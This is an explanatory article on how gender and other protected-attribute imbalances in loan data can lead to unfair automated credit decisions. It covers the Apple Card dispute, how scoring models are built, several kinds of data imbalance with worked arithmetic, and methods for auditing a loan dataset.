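# Gender and other sensitive-attribute imbalances in customer data as a source of unfair automated financial decisions

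## How lenders automate decisions and what a protected attribute is

Lenders automate credit decisions by running an applicant's details through a statistical model or a fixed set of rules, usually with nobody reading the file. The model is based on records of what the lender knew about past customers and whether they paid. Those records are seldom balanced. They may contain far more men than women, or fuller histories for one group than for another, and the groups may repay at different rates. These imbalances can make decisions unfair to women, ethnic minorities or young people, but they don't always, and much depends on what "unfair" means.

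### The Apple Card complaints

The best-known dispute about gender and automated credit concerns the Apple Card, which Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched in the United States in August 2019. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Dozens of people replied with similar stories, according to *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019). One of them, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, said his limit was 10 times his wife's.

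Jamie Heinemeier Hansson then gave her own account in *About the Apple Card* (2019). She had held credit in the US for far longer than her husband, had never paid late and had no debts. Apple Card representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and later raised her limit to match his without any real explanation.

Carey Halio, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank, replied that gender was not an input, writing "We do not know your gender or marital status" during the application. Halio attributed many of the low limits to applicants having little credit history of their own because they held only supplementary cards on a spouse's account. Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits*, printed Halio's statement beside a counterexample in which Wieczner had a limit of 20,000 dollars and her husband 7,500, though their credit scores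 were almost identical. A handful of couples can't settle the matter either way, because spouses with matching limits had no reason to post about them.

The New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applications for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair lending law. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared often had quite different credit files, for example because only one was on the mortgage, or because one held several cards and the other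 a single card. The Department did fault the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. US law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low credit limit, and Goldman Sachs had at first made customers wait six months to appeal.

This is much better evidence than the tweets, but the examiners compared only women and men whose files looked alike. That comparison can't show whether women tend to have thinner files, perhaps because of how couples arrange their accounts or how earlier lenders treated women. The Department acknowledged that lawful scoring can still perpetuate inequality, because income, assets and credit history reflect past discrimination. Outsiders can't check the result, because the report omits the regression's variables and estimates and doesn't explain how the examiners established applicants' sex when the bank said it did not know it.

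Retellings of the case are often wrong. The regulator looked for discrimination against women with credit histories similar to men's and did not find it, but an article from the Center for Financial Inclusion treats it as established. The regulator also analysed the outcomes before clearing the bank, whereas INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* attributes the clearance to the absence of gender data. The regulator was right to analyse outcomes, because other customer details can act as a proxy for gender, meaning that they carry information about it.

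### From past loans to a decision

The technology behind the card may have been ordinary. Andrew Williams of Goldman Sachs told VentureBeat (2020) that the approval algorithm was a "pretty simple decision tree", a series of yes-or-no tests, and not AI, though the regulator called the underwriting model "complex". Lenders follow much the same steps to build any model from past data, simple or complex. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes these steps in unusual detail because the central bank's staff built a scoring model of their own.

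Staff started with a table of 301,536 anonymous credit records from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies, as they stood on 30 June 2003. Each row was a person, and each column was a fact available on that date. TransUnion supplied 312 of the columns, such as the age of a person's oldest account. The label, which the model has to predict, came from the following 18 months. Staff marked a person "bad" if any account fell 90 or more days behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a write-off. They marked a person "good" if every account stayed in order, allowing one late payment of up to 30 days. They dropped everyone in between, along with people whose files contained too little information for a commercial credit score, which left 200,437 rows.

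The fairness of a credit model depends partly on which label it is trained to predict. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) allows for labels of "good credit" and "bad credit", but also for "accepted" and "rejected". A model trained to predict past acceptances will reproduce the patterns in those decisions, including any prejudice. Predicting repayment avoids this problem, but repayment labels exist only for people who received loans.

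*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses $X$ for the applicant's features, $S$ for the protected attribute (gender, for example), and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ for repayment and $Y=0$ for default. The score is the predicted probability of repayment, and the scoring function computes it from $X$ without using $S$.

The traditional way to get from the table to a score is logistic regression:

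$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the probability of repayment. Each $x$ is 1 if the applicant falls into a given range (for example, uses more than 90 percent of their available credit) and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the weights $b$ that best fit the labels, and the model builder converts them into points, which add up to the applicant's score. A typical model uses eight to fifteen characteristics, according to the Federal Reserve. Builders hold back part of the table and test the model on it. One common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the share of bads and the share of goods at or below any given score. It is 0 if the score does not separate the two groups at all and 100 if it separates them perfectly.

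Suppose an applicant's weights add up to 2.5, so the estimated probability of repayment is $p = 1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, or about 0.92. If the lender earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, lending is profitable on average when $100p > 900(1-p)$, or $p > 0.9$. The cut-off is therefore 0.9, and the applicant gets the loan. If a shorter credit history lowered the same person's sum to 2.0, $p$ would fall to about 0.88 and the lender would refuse. So one column can decide the outcome for applicants near the cut-off, and someone who has always used a spouse's card would lose points on a column such as length of credit history.

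Each lender sets its own cut-off score. The widely used FICO score, from the company Fair Isaac, runs from 300 to 850. According to Fair Isaac's figures in the Federal Reserve's report, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those who scored 760 or more. Apple describes FICO scores above 660 as "considered favorable for credit approval" for its card, but this is not a strict cut-off. VentureBeat found reports that the bank, Goldman Sachs, accepted an applicant with a score of 620 and rejected others with scores above 660. This is partly because lenders apply fixed rules in addition to scores. Goldman Sachs confirmed that it would reject an applicant solely because of a recent bankruptcy, apparently one within the past three years.

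Lenders can also automate the credit limits and interest rates they give approved applicants. For the Apple Card, Goldman Sachs sets the initial limit from the applicant's income and the minimum payments on existing debts, and Apple adds that the credit score and the use of existing credit lines count again at this stage. (Chase (2026) expects to take over the card around the start of 2028.) Other lenders divide the range of scores into bands and charge each band a different interest rate. Two groups can therefore have equal approval rates but different limits or interest rates, and the Apple Card dispute began over limits.

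### Protected attributes

A protected attribute, also called a sensitive attribute, is a characteristic whose use in decisions the law forbids or limits. For US lenders, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which originally covered sex and marital status. Congress later added race, national origin, religion, age and the receipt of public assistance. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, New York law also covers sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, disability, military status and familial status. US lenders may use age in a scoring system under certain conditions, but they may not use sex or race at all.

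Loan datasets and the studies that use them usually record gender as either female or male, and researchers label one of the two the "protected group". The US ban on using sex in lending decisions applies equally to both, so a lender may neither add nor subtract points because an applicant is a woman.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute, as when a lender gives women lower limits because they are women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. An example is a rule that applicants must work a minimum number of hours, which excludes many part-time working mothers and does little to predict default. Federal law on disparate impact is unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*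 (2026), in force since 21 July 2026, changed the provisions on disparate impact, and the Bureau no longer uses it to enforce the Act. Civil rights and community groups have sued, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### Gaps, unfairness and unlawful discrimination

People often use "bias" to mean a difference in outcomes between groups, a violation of some definition of fairness, or a breach of the law. Each can occur without the others.

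Outcomes often differ between groups. In the Federal Reserve study, Black and Hispanic people had lower average scores than non-Hispanic white and Asian people, and people under 30 had lower average scores than older people. But within every group, people with higher scores fell seriously behind on payments less often. The scores therefore helped predict repayment, and the gap in averages doesn't by itself show that they were unfair.

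Whether a score is unfair depends on the standard used to judge it. In the same study, recent immigrants repaid better than other people with the same scores, apparently because their short US credit histories resembled those of young borrowers. The scores were unfair to immigrants by the standard that people with equal scores should repay at equal rates, regardless of whether immigrants' average score was high or low.

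Whether a set of decisions counts as fair can also depend on the standard used. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, with 900 who would repay in group A and 700 in group B. If it approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default in each group, it approves 740 people from A and 620 from B. These decisions violate a standard of equal approval rates overall but satisfy one of equal approval rates among people who would repay. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) sorts the measures common in credit scoring into three families, and the choice among them is partly a moral one.

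The size of a gap between groups does not determine whether a lender is acting lawfully. A large gap may be lawful if it comes from objective differences in creditworthiness, and a lender can break the law while narrowing a gap. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* describes a trial with a Dominican bank in which a model trained only on women's records gave most of the women more credit than a model trained on men's and women's records together. A US lender that used such a women-only model would be acting illegally. The complaints about the Apple Card were about gaps between spouses, while the regulator's finding was about the law. Nobody has published a test of the card against the formal definitions of fairness.

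Banks also use similar models to choose who receives an offer, set prices, raise or cut existing customers' limits, and flag applications or payments as possible fraud. The best evidence on fairness concerns credit, mostly because repayment is a clear outcome that lenders record. If a bank never sends a person an offer, there is no record of how that person would have responded, and a payment that the bank blocks may or may not have been fraudulent. Some US mortgage lenders must also collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. For other loans, federal law generally bars lenders from asking, and credit records don't include this information either. Federal Reserve staff had to match their sample to Social Security files to identify the women in it.

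## Kinds of imbalance and how each one changes decisions

People use "imbalance" and "bias in the data" for at least five different conditions of a loan table:

- Outcome imbalance: one outcome, usually default, is much rarer than the other.
- Group-size imbalance: one group, such as women, supplies a much smaller share of the records than another.
- Selective labels, and past decisions recorded as facts: the table shows repayment only for people who received loans, or it stores somebody's earlier judgement as if it were the outcome.
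- Different base rates: the share of people who actually repay differs between groups.
- Thin or noisy records: one group's files contain less information about who will repay.

A table can have any of these conditions without the others. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, call the imbalance of outcomes and the imbalance of groups "two sides of the same coin" and argue for balancing training data on both. In their experiments, this gave fairer results on three measures. But the two imbalances change decisions in different ways, and balancing does little about the other three conditions.

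### Outcome imbalance

In most loan datasets, far more people repay than default. If 95 percent repay, a model that approves everyone is right 95 percent of the time but useless for screening. Dablain and colleagues explain that training pushes models toward approving everyone because the most numerous cases carry the most weight.

Lenders mostly avoid the problem of rare defaults by estimating each applicant's probability of default and setting the cut-off based on their profits and losses. The rarity of default then needn't hurt any group, provided the data contains enough defaults from each. For example, if 5% of 100,000 women default, the data contains 5,000 defaults by women.

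Now suppose the table has only 2,000 women, of whom 40 defaulted. The model will learn to recognize risky borrowers almost entirely from men. If, say, frequent job changes predict default among men but barely do among women, women who change jobs often will get lower scores even though they are hardly more likely to default than other women.

A careless correction can also do harm. Some analysts copy or generate extra defaults until the two outcomes are equally common. If nothing else about the table changes, this shifts everyone's log-odds of repayment by the same constant. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this result as a step in its analysis. In a table with nine repayers for every defaulter, balancing the outcomes divides everyone's odds by nine. An applicant with a true repayment probability of 92 percent (odds of 11.5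 to 1) then gets a score of about 56 percent. If the lender forgets to adjust its cut-off of 85 percent, only people with a true probability above 98 percent will get loans. The ranking of applicants hasn't changed, but a group with many members between 85 and 98 percent loses far more loans than a group whose members are mostly above 98.

### Group-size imbalance

A lender that leaves gender out of its model can't give different scores to a woman and a man whose recorded details are the same. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score for a set of details $x$ settles at the repayment rate of everybody in the table who has those details:

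$$r(x) = w\,r_{\text{women}}(x) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{men}}(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{women}}(x)$ and $r_{\text{men}}(x)$ are the repayment rates of women and men with details $x$, and $w$ is women's share of the records with those details.

INSEAD Knowledge illustrates the consequence with applicants who have three years' work experience, in a table where women are about 20 percent of past borrowers. The article gives 20 percent as a global average but cites no source for it. Suppose that among applicants with three years' experience, men repay 80 percent of the time and women 92 percent, and that the lender's cut-off is 85 percent. With 20 percent women, the pooled rate is 0.2 × 92 + 0.8 × 80 = 82.4 percent, so the lender refuses everyone, including the women, whose repayment rate is above the cut-off. If women were 50 percent of the records and both groups repaid at the same rates as before, the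 pooled rate would be 86 percent and the lender would approve everyone, including the men, whose rate is below the cut-off.

The switch happens when women make up about 42 percent of the table. Adding women helps people with these details only if it raises the share past that point.

Whether the imbalance matters depends on women's share of the people with three years' employment, which can be very different from their share of the whole table. Suppose the table has 1,000 women and 10,000 men, and that half of the women but only a fifth of the men have three years' employment. Women are then 9 percent of the table but 20 percent of the people with three years' employment. They would need to be only about 22 percent of the table to make up 42 percent of that group.

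The effect on equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay, can be large. Suppose everyone else in that table has five years' employment, and in this group women repay 96 percent of the time and men 90 percent, so the lender approves them all. Of every 1,000 women, 940 would repay, and the lender approves 480 of them (51 percent). Of every 1,000 men, 880 would repay, and the lender approves 720 of them (82 percent). A table with equal numbers of women and men would remove the gap.

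The same arithmetic can favour the smaller group. If instead women repaid 80 percent of the time at three years and men 92 percent, a table with 20 percent women would give a pooled rate of 89.6 percent. The lender would approve all the women, although their repayment rate is below the cut-off, and they would lose their loans if enough women were added to the table.

The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants repaid better than other people with the same scores, which looks like a real case of pooling. If most of the short credit histories in a table belong to young people, a short history will get a score that suits young people.

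Whether 82.4 percent is a mistake depends on who applies. Ma and colleagues distinguish between imbalance caused by sampling and imbalance that exists in the population. If women are 20 percent of both the applicants with these details and the records, 82.4 percent is the correct rate for the applicants as a whole, and a lender that can't use gender would lose money by approving them. If women are half of the applicants but a fifth of the records, the correct rate is 86 percent, and the lender is rejecting profitable applicants. Rebalancing the table corrects that error, but if the records already match the applicants, it gives up some accuracy for fairness.

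### When women's share stops mattering

If women and men with the same details repay at the same rate, the pooled rate is also the same, whatever the proportion of women and men in the data. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) similarly argue about biased records in general that if one rule is best for both groups, a lender can learn it from the advantaged group's records alone.

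The mix also does not affect decisions if both groups' rates are on the same side of the cut-off. With rates of 92 and 88 percent and a cut-off of 85 percent, the lender approves everyone at any value of $w$.

The effect disappears if the model can tell the groups apart. A model that includes gender estimates the women's rate and the men's rate separately. A model without gender can come close to doing this if other columns are strong proxies for gender, because then nearly everyone with a given set of details is of the same sex, and $w$ is near 0 or 1. So proxies can protect a small group here, although people usually regard them as a source of discrimination.

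A model too rigid to fit the real pattern is an exception to this. Suppose repayment rises steeply over the first few years of employment and then levels off, in the same way for women and men. A straight line can't follow that curve, so the software will fit the line most closely where most of the records are. If most records come from men with long careers, the line may fit badly for people early in their careers, including many of the women.

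Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 people for whom group membership made no difference to the outcome once the other variables were known. They raised the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent. They mainly studied tools that explain a model's decisions, but they also measured the model's accuracy. When the model did not use the group attribute, the accuracy gap between the groups stayed about the same as the share rose. In another simulation, the outcome depended on the other variables differently in each group, and the accuracy gap grew as that difference grew. Both results fit the pooled-rate formula.

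What remains is sampling error, which depends on the number of women and not on their share. For a repayment rate $r$ estimated from $n$ women, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

A lender with a million records, 2 percent of them women, has 20,000 women and can estimate a rate of 92 percent with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A lender with 400 records, half of them women, has a standard error of about 1.9 points, despite its perfect balance. With only 20 women, the standard error would be 6 points, nearly as large as the 7-point gap between 92 percent and the cut-off of 85 percent. Generating synthetic records of women doesn't solve this because, as Ma and colleagues point out, records made from the same few people add no independent information about the population.

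### Does group size matter in practice?

Two recent papers seem to disagree about how group-size imbalance affects the equal-opportunity gap. Ma and colleagues prove that the imbalance can create a gap by itself, while a 2025 experimental study found that the gap hardly changes when most of a group is removed from the training data.

The proof concerns a larger group A and a smaller group B. The model uses only the permitted variables, and it approves anyone whose estimated probability of a good outcome is at least 50 percent. If $\alpha$ is A's share of the data, the equal-opportunity gap is at least

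$$\frac{\kappa\,c_\Psi\,c'}{\bar\omega_A\,\bar\omega_B}\left(\alpha-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\bar\omega_A$ and $\bar\omega_B$ are the groups' shares of all the people with good outcomes. The three constants in the numerator describe the people just below the cut-off. $c'$ is the least amount by which their log-odds rise per unit of share that moves from A to B. $c_\Psi$ is a minimum density of people with good outcomes in that region. $\kappa$ is the least amount by which B's share of those people exceeds its share of good outcomes overall. If all three stay clear of zero as the imbalance grows, the guaranteed gap grows at least in proportion to $\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

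Ma and colleagues assume that $c'$ is positive throughout the region just below the cut-off, which means that people in B do better there than people in A with the same details. They also assume that B is over-represented among the good outcomes in that region and that, when the groups are the same size, A's approval rate among people with good outcomes is at least as high as B's. The employment example shares these features because women at three years repay better than men at three years, and a far larger share of women than of men are at three years. When Ma and colleagues write that group-size imbalance "alone" creates a gap, they mean that each group's behaviour stays fixed while the shares change. If the groups behaved identically at every $x$, $c'$ would be zero and the theorem would not guarantee a gap.

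They also ran a simulation with 6,000 training records, 15 variables and a logistic regression. Half of each group had good outcomes. As they cut group B from 3,000 records to 60 and enlarged group A to keep the total the same, the equal-opportunity gap generally rose, while overall accuracy changed comparatively little. But the simulated groups were very different. For two of the variables, higher values went with good outcomes in group A and bad outcomes in group B. No single rule can suit both groups in such data, so the model learns the one that suits the larger group. The paper's real data are criminal records rather than loan records.

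In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used only real data. They removed 0, 20, 80 or 100 percent of the disadvantaged group from the training data, left the test data unchanged, and did not give the model the protected attribute. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the average gaps in equal opportunity, for logistic regression in the first six rows and for neural networks on the two image datasets. It also shows how well the other variables predict group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

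| Data and disadvantaged group | Group's original share | Gap, none removed | Gap, 80% removed | Gap, all removed | Prediction of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loans, aged 25 or under | 19% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Adult (US incomes), women | 32% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult (US incomes), unmarried or divorced | 52% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), African-American | 40% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
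| Crime (US communities), not white | 42% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (US employment), not white | 11% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 46% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, darker skin | 14% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation in training data, though they warn against using this as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

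Most of their results are compatible with the theorem. For example, in the Adult data, which come from the 1994 US census, more than 2,000 women remained in the training data even after 80 percent had been removed. The other columns indicated gender well enough for the model to score women largely on their own pattern. The gap jumped only when no women were left and the model scored them by the pattern among men. The approval rate among high-earning women then fell from 53 to 41 percent, while the rate among high-earning men stayed at about 62 percent.

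The studies also differ in how much of the original data each group made up. Young borrowers were only 19 percent of the German loans, so removing all of them could shift a typical pooled rate by about a fifth of the difference between the groups, or about 2 percentage points if that difference were 12. Ma and colleagues reduced a group's share from 50 percent to 1 percent. Ceccon and colleagues note that women made up nearly half of their original chest X-ray data and that removing them had a clearer effect.

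In some of the data the effect was reversed. The approval rate among high-earning unmarried people rose from 29 to 37 percent when the training data included no unmarried people. The theory allows for this, because if the smaller group does worse than the larger one at the same $x$, leaving it out raises the pooled rate. Ma and colleagues note that a lower base rate in the smaller group makes their condition on $c'$ harder to meet, and in all eight rows of the table the disadvantaged group had the lower base rate.

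The theorem describes when group size matters, and the experiments suggest that those conditions are often missing or weak in popular research datasets. The experiments are much weaker evidence about credit. Only one dataset contains loans, and it has just 1,000. Each test set would have held about 11 young people who were good risks, and the gap varied between repetitions by more than its own average size. Neither paper tested gender in lending, where there is some evidence that it can matter. INSEAD Knowledge reports that women are better borrowers than men, other things equal, and that rebalancing by gender reduced discrimination in a simulation with loan records from the lender Home Credit. It is therefore too strong to claim that group size hardly matters in consumer credit, or that a shortage of women must hurt women.

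### Selective labels and past decisions recorded as facts

Ceccon and colleagues got much larger effects by corrupting the labels. In the training data only, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones. Relabelling 20 percent of the good outcomes raised the gap for women in the Adult data from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing every woman had done. Relabelling all of them raised it to 0.55. For young borrowers in the German data, the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.10 with 20 percent relabelled, a change well within the noise, and to 0.25 with all relabelled.

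Lenders can get such labels by training on past acceptances and refusals instead of repayment. Blum and Stangl model the problem as a labeller who marks some fraction of the disadvantaged group's good cases as bad. Suppose 92 percent of women with certain details would repay, but staff marked one in ten of those as bad. Only 82.8 percent would then be labelled good, and a model that can identify women would put them below a cut-off of 85 percent. If staff had wrongly marked only one in twenty, 87.4 percent would be labelled good, and these women would still be approved.

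Proxies have the opposite effect here from their effect under group-size imbalance. False labels on women's records lower the pooled rate slightly for everyone if the model can't tell women from men, but harm only women if it can. Ceccon and colleagues found that in the Adult data, which has strong proxies, men's approval rate among good cases barely changed when women's fell sharply. In the German data, where proxies are weaker, the rate fell for both age groups, from 89 to 79 percent for older borrowers and from 82 to 54 percent for younger ones.

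When some labels are false, adding more people from the disadvantaged group can widen the gap. In six of the eight cases where 20 percent of the good labels were false, leaving that group out completely gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between repetitions, so this result is tentative.

Even an accurate repayment column has no entries for rejected applicants. These gaps do no harm if the lender chose past borrowers using only details in the table and lent to at least some people with every relevant combination of those details. Borrowers with details $x$ then repay at the same rate as all applicants with details $x$ would have. But if the lender never lent to anyone with less than a year's employment, the table has no data on how such people would repay, and a cautious lender will keep refusing them.

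Lending decisions based on unrecorded information distort the repayment rates in the data, in either direction. Suppose loan officers lent to women with three years' employment only if they made an excellent impression at the interview, which the data doesn't record. The women in the data might repay 92 percent of the time when only 84 percent of all women with three years' employment would. The model will then overestimate how likely the next such woman is to repay, leading to loans that some women can't repay.

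The opposite happens if a group's good borrowers are missing. Blum and Stangl suggest that people may be absent for cultural reasons or because they have other options. For example, a creditworthy woman who uses her husband's account may never appear as a borrower. If 90 of every 100 women with the same details would repay, but the data includes only 30 of them and all 10 who default, the recorded repayment rate is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, and a lender with a cut-off of 85 percent would refuse all 100.

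These problems are hard to notice because the records held back for testing contain the same false labels and leave out the same people. A model can therefore pass its tests by reproducing these errors.

### Different base rates

False labels and missing people can make equal base rates look different. Base rates can also really differ, for example because one group has lower incomes or less secure jobs.

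Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant missed a payment in the past year. In both groups, 95 percent of applicants who didn't miss a payment will repay, as will 70 percent of those who missed a payment. In group A, 10 percent missed a payment, and in group B 30 percent did. The base rates of repayment are then 92.5 percent for A and 87.5 percent for B. If the lender requires at least an 85 percent chance of repayment, it refuses everyone who missed a payment.

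The scores in this example are correct for both groups, so people with the same score repay at the same rate. But the lender approves 92 percent of the people in A who would repay and only 76 percent of those in B, because a larger share of B's good borrowers have a missed payment on file. Whether this is unfair depends partly on why people in B missed more payments.

Ma and colleagues also prove, under assumptions like those for group size, that a difference in base rates creates an equal-opportunity gap and that the guaranteed minimum gap rises with the difference. In their simulation, each group had 3,000 records, and they reduced the number of good outcomes in group B from 1,500 to 30. The gap grew and then shrank, because the model eventually missed good cases in both groups. A model can therefore have a small gap and still treat both groups badly.

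Different base rates do not harm good borrowers if the lender has good enough information. If the columns separated everyone who would repay from everyone who would default, the lender would approve 925 of every 1,000 people in A and 875 in B, and every creditworthy person in either group would get a loan. If a 5-point difference in base rates becomes a 16-point difference in equal opportunity, the cause is how little the lender knows about each applicant.

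### Thin or noisy records

Lenders often know less about some groups, such as spouses who have only ever held supplementary cards, than about others. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examines this problem in consumer credit.

Thin files pull people's scores towards their group's average. Suppose two groups are each half safe borrowers, who have a 95 percent chance of repaying, and half risky borrowers, who have a 75 percent chance. The lender can tell them apart in the group with full files but not in the group with thin files, where everyone gets the average score of 85 percent.

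With a cut-off of 88 percent, the lender approves the safe half of the group with full files and nobody with a thin file. It refuses safe people with thin files even though the two groups have the same base rate, the same number of records and truthful labels. With a cut-off of 82 percent, the lender approves everyone with a thin file, including the risky half, but still refuses risky people with full files. Thin files hurt a group if the cut-off is above the group's average and help it if the cut-off is below.

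This can happen even when files aren't empty. If the columns identify safe and risky people correctly 80 percent of the time, someone who looks safe scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91 percent and gets the loan at a cut-off of 88 percent. If the columns are right only 60 percent of the time, the same person scores 87 percent and doesn't get it.

Comparing predicted with actual repayment won't reveal the problem, because people with thin files who are given an 85 percent chance of repaying do repay 85 percent of the time. Doubling the number of women with thin files in the data wouldn't solve it either, because the lender would still give each of them 85 percent, which is their true average. To separate safe borrowers from risky ones, the lender needs more information about each woman, such as how she has paid her rent or the bills on a shared account.

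## Finding sensitive attributes and imbalances in a dataset

An analyst can find many of these imbalances by exploring the loan table before training a credit model. The usual practice dataset is UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), a table of 1,000 German loans with 20 columns about the borrower and loan and one for the outcome. Most researchers misread its gender column, but their calculations can be used on any loan table.

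### Reading the data dictionary

A search for sensitive attributes starts with the data dictionary, which lists what each column and code means. In the German data, age has its own column, but gender shares one with marital status, called "Personal status and sex". Each of its five codes combines the two, for example "male : single". The archive tags this column only as marital status, so filtering the columns by tag would miss gender.

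The data dictionary also defines the outcome column. In the credit approval dataset, another common practice file, the outcome for each of the 690 card applications is whether the lender approved it, not whether the customer repaid. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* treats one of that file's columns as "Sex", but that label is someone's guess, because the publishers replaced all the column names with meaningless symbols to protect customers.

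Datasets can also record missing information under ordinary category codes. The archive lists no missing values for the German data, but one code means "unknown/ no savings account" and another means "unknown / no property". A borrower whose savings the bank never recorded therefore gets the same code as one who has no savings account.

### Counting and comparing groups

The next step is to count the records and defaults in each group. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022) counted 310 women in the German data, of whom 109 defaulted, and 690 men, of whom 191 defaulted. The default rate was 35.2 percent for women and 27.7 percent for men.

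The gap of 7.5 percentage points could be luck. If women and men really defaulted at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be the overall 30 percent, and the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 \times \left(\frac{1}{310}+\frac{1}{690}\right)} = 0.031$$

Dividing 0.075 by 0.031 gives a $z$ of about 2.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 2 percent of the time ($p \approx 0.02$). The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 point to 14, so even if the column were right, the true difference could be trivial or very large. (This tests how borrowers repaid. Testing a model's decisions requires choosing a definition of fairness first.)

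Checking sensitive attributes one at a time can miss large differences between groups defined by two attributes. In *Fair Models in Credit*, Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) studied 129,457 borrowers from a Spanish lender that makes loans of up to 700 euros. About 35 percent of women and 36 percent of men defaulted. Borrowers under 25 also had a default rate of 36 percent, close to the average, so an analyst who checked only gender and age, one at a time, would have found almost no difference. The default rate was 41 percent among single parents and 48 percent among single parents under 25.

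Combining attributes produces many small groups, which makes the results less reliable. For a group of 50 people with a default rate of 30 percent, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The five attributes that Kim and colleagues used make up to 57 two-way groups. If none of these groups really differed from the rest, about three would still look different at the usual 5 percent significance level. It makes sense to choose the combinations in advance, or to check any surprising one on new data.

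Missing values also need to be counted by group, because analysts often delete incomplete records. Suppose a table has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and 30 percent of the women's records but only 10 percent of the men's are incomplete. Deleting the incomplete records removes 20 percent of the table and leaves 3,500 women and 4,500 men, so women's share falls from 50 to 44 percent. *An Experimental Study* deleted a similar proportion, 22 percent, when it cut a file from a credit-scoring competition run by the data-mining conference PAKDD from 50,000 records to 38,896.

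The last comparison at this stage is between the groups' values in every other column. In the usual reading of the German data, Hurlin and colleagues found that women tended to be younger, were less likely to own their homes and had spent less time with their employers. Differences like these show which columns a model could use as proxies for gender, and where one group's records may contain less useful information.

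### Measuring association with gender and default

With dozens of columns, it helps to have one number for how closely two of them are related. Cramér's V does this for columns made of categories:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of categories in the two columns. To get $\chi^2$, the analyst calculates how many records each combination of categories would contain if the columns were unrelated, squares the difference between the actual and expected counts, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. In the German data, 30 percent of the 310 women, or 93, would have defaulted if gender and outcome were unrelated, but 109 did. Adding up the results for all four combinations of gender and outcome gives $\chi^2 = 5.7$, so $V = \sqrt{5.7/1000}$, or about 0.08. V ranges from 0 for unrelated columns to 1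 for a complete association, so the association between gender and default is weak.

V is useful alongside $p$ because $p$ depends heavily on sample size. The gap between women and men in the Spanish data is less than 1 percentage point, but with 129,457 borrowers it has a $z$ of 3.2 and a $p$ of about 0.0015. Judged by $p$ alone, the Spanish gap is better established than the German gap of 7.5 points, but its V is only 0.009.

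In small datasets, V is misleading for columns with many categories. The German data has ten loan purposes, so even if purpose had nothing to do with gender, $\chi^2$ would average about 9, giving a V of about 0.09. A V of 0.09 for purpose would therefore be no cause for concern, even though it is higher than the V between gender and default. Numerical columns such as age need to be divided into ranges first, and the choice of ranges changes V.

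Hurlin and colleagues plotted each column's Cramér's V with default against its Cramér's V with gender. A column that scores high on both is a worry because it is useful to the model and a proxy for gender. They found no such column in the German data. Yet some of the models they trained without gender still treated men and women differently, because several columns that are each weakly related to gender can together identify it.

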